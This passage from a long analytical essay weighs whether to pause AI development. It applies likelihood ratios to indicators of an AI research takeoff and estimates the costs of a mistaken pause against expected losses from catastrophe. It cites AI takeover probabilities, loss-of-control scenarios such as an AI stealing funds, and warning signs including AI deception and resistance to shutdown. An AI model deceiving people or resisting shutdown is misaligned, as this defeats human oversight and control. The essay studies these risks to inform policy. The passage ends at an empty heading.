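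**Time horizons.** METR also measures the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR previously estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised tests that METR published in January 2026, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year. It also offers an explanation that doesn't require a takeoff. Companies were quickly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and that increase must slow once it takes up a sizable share of their computing power. Faster growth in the horizon is therefore fairly probable whether or not a takeoff is under way.

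The newest models are also too capable for the test to measure well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that the January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Once a model reaches the top of the scale, an ordinary improvement and an explosive one give nearly the same reading, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. METR also publishes the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon and so should remain measurable for longer.

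In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, from no AI to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous in August.

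We would expect a jump from 1% to 26% in six months early in a takeoff, but also if models became reliable enough for staff to delegate many similar tasks at about the same time. The index measures how much of the work models do, while the takeoff condition depends on how much that work speeds up the next round of discoveries. If the remaining tasks limit overall progress, the models' share can rise steeply while the pace of discovery barely changes.

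**Code written by models.** Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share's rise from a few per cent was impressive, but it cannot pass 100%, so further increases can do little to distinguish a strong loop from a weak one. The share also counts lines regardless of their quality or importance. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

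The most official signal comes from Anthropic, which declared in a share-offering document filed on 10 November that its own alarm threshold for doubled progress had been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had stated in the documentation for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

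Whether a company announces that a threshold has been crossed depends on both the evidence and the company's cutoff. A cautious company announces early, so its announcement is weaker evidence than the same announcement from a reluctant company. Similarly, a warning from the Melbourne forecasters meant less than it would have from forecasters who waited for an 11.7% chance. The numbers behind an announcement are therefore more useful than the announcement itself.

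### Readings that share a cause

We can turn these considerations into likelihood ratios by assigning each reading a pair of probabilities. The probabilities below are illustrative judgments, not measurements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Reading | Probability if a takeoff has begun | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent speed-up in Epoch's index | 50% | 80% | 0.6 |
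| Anthropic's index growing 1.9 times as fast | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Time horizons at the limit of measurement | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Share of research led by Claude up from 1% to 26% | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| Over 80% of code written by Claude | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's twofold test declared met | 70% | 35% | 2 |

The likelihood ratios in the last column can be multiplied only if the readings are independent within each state, so that someone who already knew whether a takeoff had begun would learn nothing about one reading from another. Their product is about 11, which is well above the 5.4 that someone with a prior of 2% needs and would raise her credence to 18%. But these readings are not independent. If Anthropic trains a model that is unusually good at programming, the model's benchmark scores rise, it writes more of the code, staff let it lead more projects, and the company comes closer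 to its threshold. This could all happen with or without a self-sustaining loop.

Suppose such a model has a 90% chance of existing if a takeoff has begun and a 30% chance if not. Each of two indicators has a 90% chance of reading high if the model exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and nothing else connects them to a takeoff. One high reading then has a probability of 82% with a takeoff and 34% without, for a ratio of 2.4. The probability that both read high is 73% with a takeoff and 25% without, so the correct ratio for the pair is 2.9, and a prior of 2% should rise only to about 6%. Multiplying the two separate ratios would give 5.8, which would justify a pause at the same prior. The correct ratio can never exceed 3, however many such indicators read high, because they can only establish that the model exists, and its existence is three times as probable with a takeoff as without.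 Multiplying the separate ratios for ten high readings would give more than 6,000.

The correct procedure is to multiply the likelihood ratio for the first reading by the ratio for the second *given the first*, and so on. Someone who already knows that Anthropic's index has been growing 1.9 times as fast learns little more when the company declares that it has met its twofold test. If we assign the four Anthropic readings a combined ratio of 4, the ratio for all six readings in the table is about 3, which raises a prior of 2% to about 6%.

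Indicators add more evidence when their sources of error differ. Todd considers the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. The market sets this price, so a company's choice of benchmarks can't affect it, although growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise it. In spring 2026 Todd combined several kinds of evidence and concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Matching results from a second AI company would also help, as long as its speed-up didn't come from copying the first.

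### Figures that companies report about themselves

Self-reported figures deserve less weight because a company may report a high figure whether or not a takeoff is under way. Suppose a high figure has a 60% probability during a takeoff and a 10% probability otherwise, a ratio of 6. If there is also a 30% chance that the company would have published a high figure regardless, because of enthusiasm, a flattering method or a wish to impress investors, the probabilities rise to 72% and 37%, and the ratio falls to about 2.

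This weakness is plainest in staff surveys. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice what they had claimed for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort in informal polls and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) examined the survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

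Companies can also understate the speed-up from AI. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up but put it below twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Because the errors can go either way, the remedy is to move the likelihood ratio closer to 1 rather than simply subtract from every company figure.

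An outside review reduces the problem. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though KSL reports that the companies provide access and let it use their models for free. But METR says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which is right. The public can therefore weigh mainly the fact that METR reached this conclusion after seeing the data. That fact also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how often METR would reach the same conclusion if there were no takeoff.

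### Working without past cases

Nobody can draw a real ROC curve for any of these indicators. A hit rate is the share of past takeoffs that an indicator detected, and there have been no takeoffs that everyone recognizes. Researchers can learn something about false alarms from earlier data, such as the faster trend that began in 2024, but only if they agree that no takeoff was under way. The auditor's bell curves had precise averages only because they were invented. Real takeoffs could differ so much that no single average would describe them.

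The objection is right about the curve, but a decision needs only a likelihood ratio for the reading that arrived, and people can judge that directly. They can say how surprised they would be by a given reading in each state, preferably before they see it, because someone who already knows the result can easily persuade herself that her favoured theory predicted it. Intelligence agencies guard against this with indications and warning, in which analysts list the signs of a threat in advance and then record which ones appear. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to AI systems escaping human control, using seven signs such as deception and resistance to shutdown. It finds that all seven have already appeared somewhere, if only in experiments, so recording only whether each sign has appeared would no longer distinguish one situation from another.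 Its six warning levels depend instead on how widespread and harmful the behaviour is. A list for takeoffs could also include the probability of each reading in each state.

A person's earlier forecasts also limit how far new evidence can raise her credence in a takeoff. By Bayes' theorem, her credence after a reading is at most her prior divided by the probability she had given to seeing that reading. If her prior was 2% and she had given a 25% probability to a speed-up of 1.9 or more, her credence can now be at most 8%. If her threshold for pausing is 10%, she should not pause on this evidence, however likely she thinks such a speed-up would be in a takeoff. If she had given that speed-up a probability of only 10%, her credence could be as high as 20%, and she would have to estimate the likelihood ratio. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up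 of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while Mowshowitz himself was not surprised by METR's result. Greenblatt could therefore reasonably update much more than Mowshowitz on the same result.

A rough range for the likelihood ratio is often enough. Suppose a panel can agree only that the ratio for the combined evidence is between 1.5 and 6. With threshold odds of 1 to 9, anyone whose prior was above 6.9% should pause and anyone whose prior was below 1.8% should carry on, whatever the exact value in that range. A more exact estimate would matter only to people whose priors were between those two figures.

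## What a mistaken pause would cost

The threshold odds of 1 to 9 used so far rest on invented costs. The first to replace is *C*, the cost of a pause, and the simplest case is a one-year pause when no takeoff is under way. Such a pause prevents nothing, so its cost is the whole difference between the world with it and the world without it.

Published figures cover overlapping parts of this difference. If a company can't train a better model, its customers produce less than they would have, it earns less, its shares fall and it orders fewer chips. Adding up these four losses would count much of the same harm several times. The basic cost to society is what people would have produced or enjoyed without the pause. The falls in revenue, share prices and chip orders are mostly that same cost reaching companies, investors and suppliers. They add to it only when they cause further damage, such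 as when a stock-market crash puts people out of work.

### Late benefits and lost benefits

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that widespread use of AI could raise yearly world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. These figures imply a world output of about $100 trillion. Output has grown since the forecast, but $100 trillion is a convenient base because 1% of it is $1 trillion.

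If the 7% gain arrives evenly, at 0.7 points a year, and then levels off, a pause that delays all of it by a year leaves output 0.7% lower in each of ten years. After that, output is the same as it would have been without the pause. The total loss is 7% of one year's output. The total is the same if the gain arrives unevenly, because the world still has the full gain for one year less.

If the world never makes up the lost year, output stays 0.7% lower for good. To value a permanent gap, economists divide it by a discount rate, which measures how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed. At 5%, the gap is worth 0.7/5, or 14% of a year's output. If the pause led people to abandon AI altogether, it would amount to a ban, and the gap would be 7%, worth 7/5, or 140% of a year's output.

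The division by the discount rate comes from *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020), which concludes that innovation repays its cost many times over. In an example from a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2020), innovation raises output per worker by 1.8% a year. At a 5% discount rate, a year without any innovation would therefore cost 1.8/5, or 36%, of a year's output. If AI is one technology among many, this is a useful upper bound on the cost of pausing its development for a year.

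Some high estimates of the cost of a pause mainly measure the cost of a permanent slowdown. Bayesian Investor (2026), an investing blog, models a two-year international pause starting in 2028 and puts the present value of the lost AI revenue at $112 trillion. The model also assumes that regulation holds AI progress to half its unrestricted rate after the pause ends. Only about $1.8 trillion of the lost revenue falls within the two years of the pause.

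### What a year of better models adds

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise US output by only 0.93 to 1.56% in total over ten years. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give a much higher forecast, included in Cunningham's (2025) collection of published forecasts, in which AI adds 18% over ten years and then raises growth by a further percentage point a year. The 18% comes from assuming that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that their work accounts for 60% of the economy.

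In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median economist surveyed forecast US growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030, or 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. The difference of 0.8 percentage points is close to Goldman's 0.7. It may be too high for a false alarm, since the rapid scenario includes AI researchers that compress years of work into months or days, which closely resembles a takeoff. The economists often mentioned that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. If slow adoption is what limits AI's effect on productivity, a year without new models would cost little, because businesses would still be learning to use the old ones.

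*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the same Forecasting Research Institute survey, calculates that the rapid scenario would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists' overall forecast. Giving up rapid progress entirely would forgo that gain, but starting the same faster growth one year late would leave the economy only about 1% smaller in 2050 than starting on time.

People would keep their existing models during a training halt. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) can be used to separate the gains from those models from the gains from new ones. It estimates that language models will raise productivity by about 20% over a decade, by multiplying the share of tasks they can do (19.9%), the average productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The 175.1% combines an 81.3% gain with existing models and five years of progress,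 with each year cutting the time a task takes by 8%. Without those five years, the same multiplication gives about 9%, so nearly half of the benefit would come from models that already exist. With four years of progress instead of five, it gives 17.4%, so a lost year would lower output by about 2.5%.

That estimate is high because it extrapolates from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to a fifth of all work, and ignores the slow adoption that the surveyed economists expect. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly over how much highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less over how fast AI would improve. People could therefore agree exactly on how much a pause would slow AI progress and still disagree by a factor of ten or more about its cost.

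### Postponed medicine

National income leaves out most of the value of longer lives. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy calculates what the United States would gain if technological progress ran 5% faster for a single year. Income per person would grow by 2.1% that year instead of the usual 2%, leaving each American about $90 a year better off. Over 25 remaining working years and 340 million people, that comes to $765 billion. Life expectancy normally rises by about 0.1 years annually, so 5% faster progress would add another 1.8 days per person. Clancy values a year of life at $282,000, the bottom of a US government range, which makes the extra days worth $479 billion.

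The same calculation gives the losses from a year of slower progress. If AI contributes to medicine in the same proportion as to everything else, people would lose about 63 cents' worth of health for each dollar of income lost to a pause. AI may contribute far more to medicine than that. If a year of better models would have doubled the usual gain in life expectancy, a pause would deprive each person of 0.1 years of life expectancy. At Clancy's value, that loss is worth $28,200 each, or 31% of US output per person.

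The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, similarly values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In his model, lower mortality is the only benefit of AI that can make large existential risks acceptable even to cautious people. But better models don't shorten clinical trials by much, and a pause need not cover specialised tools. IFP suggests that people and chips could move from automated AI research to applications like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. (How to weigh deaths during a delay is also a moral question, discussed in a later section.)

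### Spending, revenue and share prices

In late 2025, the biggest technology companies planned to spend about $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*. That averages around $1 trillion a year from 2026, or 1% of world output. This spending is not the cost of a pause, because if companies stop building data centers, the engineers, steel and electricity become available for other uses, although not immediately. Money already spent on chips isn't a cost of pausing either, since it is gone whether or not anyone pauses.

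Society would lose the work that the equipment would have done. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) projects that once the new data centers are fully running, their sales will add about as much to GDP as companies spend on expanding them. On that projection, leaving all of this equipment idle for a year might cost roughly $1 trillion. If customers could use the chips that had been training models, the loss would be much smaller.

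Pausing research can cost far more than the amount spent on it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, uses a toy example in which the world spends $2 trillion a year on research and development and gets productivity growth of 1%. If a pause stopped a tenth of that research for a year, it would save $200 billion and reduce growth by 0.1 percentage points. Output would be about 0.1% lower from then on. At a 5% discount rate, that permanent loss would equal 2% of a year's output, or $2 trillion. The loss would be smaller if the idle researchers found something else useful to study.

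Revenue is a better measure of what a pause interrupts. Bayesian Investor assumes that AI revenue grows from $570 billion in 2026 to $930 billion in 2027. In the first year of the modelled pause, revenue falls only 2%, to $911 billion, because companies keep selling their existing models. Without the pause it would have reached $1.52 trillion, so nearly all of the lost revenue is growth that didn't happen.

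Revenue also leaves out the value users get from the models beyond what they pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimates this surplus at $183 billion a year for American consumers in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The researchers offered people money to give up all AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the mean amount users wanted was $124.50 but the median was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. These users would lose a great deal if a pause shut down existing models, but little if it only halted training.

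The most visible effect would be on financial markets. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI and that a record third of US wealth was in those shares. In Bayesian Investor's model, the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 27.8% when the pause begins and is still down 17.6% a year later, a loss of $12.7 trillion. The model assumes that AI would otherwise have raised economic growth to 30% a year by 2040, and that investors in 2028 partly foresee this. If investors expected less growth, the losses would be smaller.

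The length of the pause seems to have little effect on the crash. Shortening it from two years to one changes the immediate fall only from 27.8% to 27.5%, so investors in the model are mainly reacting to the regulation they expect afterwards. Companies outside AI lose 12% at first but are down only 0.6% after a year, so nearly all of their fall comes from temporary panic. A government that announced a firm end date and had a record of keeping its promises could probably reduce both effects.

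Shareholders' losses mostly reflect the expected future output already counted above. A crash could also cause a recession, which would be a separate cost. If households cut spending by three cents for each dollar of the $12.7 trillion, demand would fall by about $380 billion, or 0.4% of world output. Central banks could offset some of this by lowering interest rates.

### How the design changes the bill

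AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that a first, temporary pause could require companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. Companies would keep most of their current revenue and might sell more, since they could use their training chips to serve customers. But without an exemption, the rule would also stop safety research that needs those chips.

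A ban on new data centers would be a poor substitute. IFP objects that it would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new AI resources for other problems. Companies could still train models in existing data centers, so the ban would sacrifice growth in services without reliably stopping the feedback loop. Closing existing data centers would stop the loop, but it would also eliminate current revenue and the users' surplus.

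AI Futures Project warns that if governments agreed on an international pause without preparing for it, each country might have to shut down most of its advanced chips temporarily, because nobody could quickly verify what the chips were doing. With an inspection system, the chips could stay on. A year-long shutdown might cost around a trillion dollars, so building that system would be worthwhile even if it cost tens of billions and had only a modest chance of being needed.

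### Ground lost to a rival

If only American companies pause, Chinese companies can catch up. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to close it during a US-only pause, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training its models on the outputs of American ones.

The commercial part of this loss mostly cancels out in a world total, because when a contract moves from an American company to a Chinese one, one country loses and the other gains. US officials and the company's shareholders would still count it. The strategic part is a loss for everyone if a narrower lead makes war, coercion or careless racing more likely, but it has no market price. The strategic loss could even be negative. AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models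 from theft by a determined state, so pausing while they improve security might leave them further ahead later.

In the cost–loss model, ground lost to a rival counts as part of the cost *C* if the alarm was false. A solo pause therefore has a higher false-alarm cost than a joint one, even if both stop the same work for the same time. If a takeoff had begun, the lost ground counts instead as lower effectiveness, where effectiveness is the fraction of the loss *L* that a pause averts. This is because a rival that carries on may cause the same catastrophe that others paused to prevent. Adding the lost ground to *C* as well would count it twice.

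### Stored-up chips and ideas

During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. Critics argue that developers would use the accumulated chips and ideas all at once when the pause ended, causing a jump in progress. AI Futures Project, which favours slowing down, shares some of this concern. It calls unused computing power "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast takeoff after an international agreement broke down, and notes that companies might generate training data during a pause to use afterwards.

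If developers catch up after a mistaken pause, the cost of delay falls, but progress is faster than normal while they do. Suppose models normally advance by one unit a year. In the year after a one-year pause, developers advance by the usual unit and also regain half of the one they missed. The world is then six months behind, which halves the cost of delay, but progress that year is 1.5 times as fast as normal. If they regain the whole unit, no lasting delay remains, but progress is twice as fast for that year, which could look like a takeoff on many of the indicators. A critic therefore can't count both a lost year and a complete rebound against the pause. Any harm from a complete rebound would come from its speed, which would leave people less time to adapt.

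A complete rebound also seems unlikely after a one-year pause. A company whose chips were serving customers would have to give up revenue to move them back to training. Companies forbidden to train would probably also order fewer chips. Bayesian Investor assumes they would, with training budgets falling by 90%. Ideas hold their value better than chips, but researchers can't tell which ones work until they run the experiments. Safety researchers would be accumulating ideas too. AI Futures Project considers the rebound less important for a domestic pause, which could last only about a year before China caught up, than for an international agreement lasting many years. Some rebound is still likely, because companies can return chips to training far faster than anyone can build new ones.

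### Low, middle and high estimates

Combining these parts gives three rough totals for a mistaken one-year pause. All figures are percentages of one year's world output, and the choice of inputs for each column is a matter of judgment.

| Part of the cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output delayed or lost | 0.6 | 3.5 | 50 |
| Medical benefits | 0.4 | 2.2 | 31 |
| Idle equipment and market disruption | 0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
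| Ground lost to a rival | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1** | **7** | **93** |

The low column uses the 1.25% midpoint of Acemoglu's range and assumes that half of it depends on new models and arrives a year late. Health adds 63 cents per dollar, as in Clancy's calculation. The column also assumes that the pause is international and well prepared, so chips keep working, investors stay calm and no rival gains ground.

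The middle column does the same with Goldman's 7%. It adds 0.4% for the fall in household spending and 0.1% for a tenth of the equipment standing idle. The 1% for a rival is equivalent to a 1% chance of a strategic loss worth a year's output.

In the high column, the world permanently loses the 2.5% of output that a year of model progress would have added, which is worth 2.5/5, or 50%. Everyone also loses the 0.1 years of life expectancy calculated above, valued in proportion to each country's income. Governments shut down the data centers, which costs 1% in output and 0.2% in American users' surplus, and a deeper crash costs another 1%. The chance of the same strategic loss is 10%.

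The high estimate requires many things to go wrong at once. It also assumes that AI would add 2.5 percentage points to yearly growth without a takeoff, which is more than all innovation adds in Marginal Revolution's example. The low estimate requires more international cooperation than exists today. The middle estimate is more plausible than either, but still rough. It would fall to about 4% if developers quickly regained half of the lost progress, and rise to about 13% if they never made up the lost year.

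The table omits the effect of postponing a takeoff that would otherwise have begun later. A year's delay could be a greater loss than everything in the table if that takeoff would have gone well, but it would be a benefit if the takeoff would have gone badly. The table also omits the damage that a false alarm does to later warnings, which depends on how often people expect to need them.

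## What failing to pause in time could lose

The other half of the ratio is *L*, the expected harm if a takeoff has begun and nobody pauses. It is the product of two quantities:

$$L = qV$$

Here *q* is the probability that an unpaused takeoff ends in catastrophe, and *V* is the value lost if it does. The rule *p* > *C/L* then becomes

$$pq > \frac{C}{V}$$

The left side is a person's credence in catastrophe, not in a takeoff. Suppose a pause costs 7% of a year's world output, the middle estimate above, and a catastrophe would cost five years' output, so *C/V* is 1.4%. Someone who gives a takeoff a 10% chance, and thinks one in ten unpaused takeoffs ends in catastrophe, has a 1% credence in catastrophe and should not pause. If she left out *q*, she would compare 10% with 1.4% and pause.

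People with the same credence in disaster can also update very differently on the same evidence. If an economist thinks a takeoff is 50% likely and *q* is 4%, and an engineer thinks a takeoff is 4% likely and *q* is 50%, both have a 2% credence in disaster. Evidence that is three times as probable with a takeoff as without one would raise the economist's credence in disaster only to 3%, but the engineer's to 5.6%. Evidence that safety techniques work would change *q* instead, and measurements of research speed provide little evidence about *q*.

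### Probabilities with different conditions

The AI Futures Project gives the published figure closest to *q*, a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed takeoff. That takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figure is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, as *q* requires, but the group says it is highly uncertain and offers the number only "for the sake of example". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around the 75% and also treats it as the group's judgment, not as an estimate.

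A constant risk of catastrophe of about 7.4% a month would compound to 75% over 18 months. At that rate, pausing three months late would add a 21% risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project expects the early stages to be less dangerous than the later ones. If so, a short delay would add less risk.

The figure also depends on what counts as a takeover. An early marker would be when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data center, and a late one would be a billion deaths. People may find it harder to agree on an early marker, but governments may lose the power to intervene long before a late one arrives.

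Other well-known forecasts give the chance of an AI takeover by a certain date, whether or not a takeoff happens. In September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25% and the chance of transformative AI by then at 81%. If a takeover requires transformative AI, the chance of one given such AI is 25/81, or about 31%. For the five forecasters who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, the same division gives 16%. Transformative AI could also arrive without a takeoff. If only half of the worlds with transformative AI had a takeoff, and all of the takeovers happened in that half, *q* would be 62% using the full group's forecasts.

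AI researchers have answered an even broader question in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, some of whom estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next round, from December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Only 10% of the researchers invited to that round replied, and those at frontier companies were probably underrepresented.

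To turn such an answer into *q*, let *u* be a person's answer, *t* the probability she gives to an unpaused takeoff ever happening, and *r* the risk she sees if none happens. Then *u* = *tq* + (1 − *t*)*r*, so

$$q = \frac{u-(1-t)\,r}{t}$$

The surveys don't report *t* or *r*, so the values below are invented. They show what an answer of 10% could mean:

| Chance of an unpaused takeoff (*t*) | Risk without one (*r*) | Implied *q* |
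|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 5% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |

The adjustment raises the figure whenever a person thinks an unpaused takeoff is more dangerous than the alternatives. It also corrects for expected intervention. As a reader's comment on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out, some optimistic forecasters probably assume that governments will restrict AI. Someone who is calm because she expects a pause has a low *t*, and her *q* may be high. Her optimism is then no argument against pausing. (*t* is not the same as *p*, which is the credence that a takeoff has begun already.)

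A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, does condition on fast progress. In May and June 2026, it asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert forecast was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, it was 0.08%, 1% and 2%. These figures are probably too low for *q*, because they leave out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, and because some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

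Individual estimates vary far more than these medians. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of 70% within three years, reportedly from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. The groups discussed their reasons at length, but neither changed its estimate much.

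### From contained accidents to extinction

*V* depends on which catastrophe happens. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and found 12 concrete enough to estimate the damage. They call the mildest events "deviations", which cause less than about $1.4 billion of damage. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can eventually contain it, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction.

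In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system steals about $3 billion. In another, AI systems help terrorists release biological weapons, causing a loss that Stix and colleagues put at $14.4 trillion by comparison with Covid-19. In a third, people have to shut down a network of automated companies that the economy has come to depend on. They assume this would cut world output by 15%, or $16.7 trillion, a fall like that of the Great Depression.

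Such losses would rarely justify a one-year pause on their own. If a pause cost 7% of a year's output and every unpaused takeoff caused a loss of 15%, the threshold would be 47%. If only half of unpaused takeoffs caused that loss, it would be 93%. But the $16.7 trillion covers only the depth of the slump, and the original scenario describes decades of dislocation. Ten years at 15% would total 150% of a year's output, and the threshold would fall to about 5% if every unpaused takeoff caused that loss.

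Stix and colleagues left permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide their future, out of these loss estimates because they found it too uncertain. Forecasters often include it in their forecasts. *AGI catastrophe and takeover* notes that extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, which also covers permanent disempowerment. So it would be a mistake to multiply a 25% chance of takeover by the loss from extinction without considering how many takeovers would end in extinction.

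People could also cause a catastrophe with AI systems that do what they are told. A takeoff might give a few people the means to build new weapons, or make one government or company too powerful for anyone to check. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could severely erode checks on power between states, companies and branches of government. The AI Futures Project's 75% is the probability of a takeover by AI, so it doesn't include these risks.

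In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. Even with practical safeguards, they gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralization of power. But a financial loss of $100 billion, less than 0.1% of a year's world output, was enough to count as catastrophic. Damage to democracy is harder to express in dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid.

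If the outcomes don't overlap, *L* is the sum of each outcome's probability times the loss it would cause. The sum should include only the losses that a takeoff adds, since existing models can already help criminals and a pause in training would not prevent that.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

One way to price *V* is to use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much money people will accept to take small risks. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $900 to take a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they accept $9 million for one expected death. Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, multiplies $9 million by 8 billion people to get $72 quadrillion. He intends this as an upper bound, and the value of a statistical life in poorer countries can be as low as $1 million.

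Stix and colleagues put the cost of extinction far lower, at $543.5 trillion. They average the world's total wealth with an older estimate by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued each life at only $50,000. His total of $600 trillion implies 12 billion people. At the same value per life, the total for today's population would be $400 trillion.

*V* can also be the value of all the output a catastrophe would prevent. If output would not have grown, losing all of it for good costs 1/0.05, or 20 years' output, at the 5% discount rate used for the cost of a pause, and 50 years' output at 2%.

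The table below compares the methods, taking world output as $111.3 trillion, as Stix and colleagues do. The last column shows how high *pq* must be to justify a one-year pause that costs 7% of a year's output.

| Method | *V* | Years of world output | Credence in disaster needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $487 trillion | 4.4 | 1.6% |
| Posner's $50,000 a life | $600 trillion | 5.4 | 1.3% |
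| All future output, discounted at 5% | $2.2 quadrillion | 20 | 0.35% |
| $1 million a life | $8 quadrillion | 72 | 0.1% |
| $9 million a life | $72 quadrillion | 650 | 0.01% |

Both approaches break down when the loss is very large. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks. At $9 million a life, an average person should be willing to pay $90,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than most people in the world earn in several years. For the whole population, that would total six and a half years of world output, which nobody could pay. The method also treats extinction as 8 billion separate deaths, so it leaves out future generations, which a later section covers.

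Pricing by output fails in a different way. Wealth has a price because somebody could buy it, and after extinction there would be no buyers. Output is also the wrong measure if people survive but lose control. If AI systems took over without killing anyone and ran the factories at twice their former output, the takeover would count as an enormous gain when measured by world output and as no loss when measured by the value of a statistical life. Neither method can price permanent disempowerment or a dictatorship, although these are among the outcomes people fear most.

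### When the loss swamps everything else

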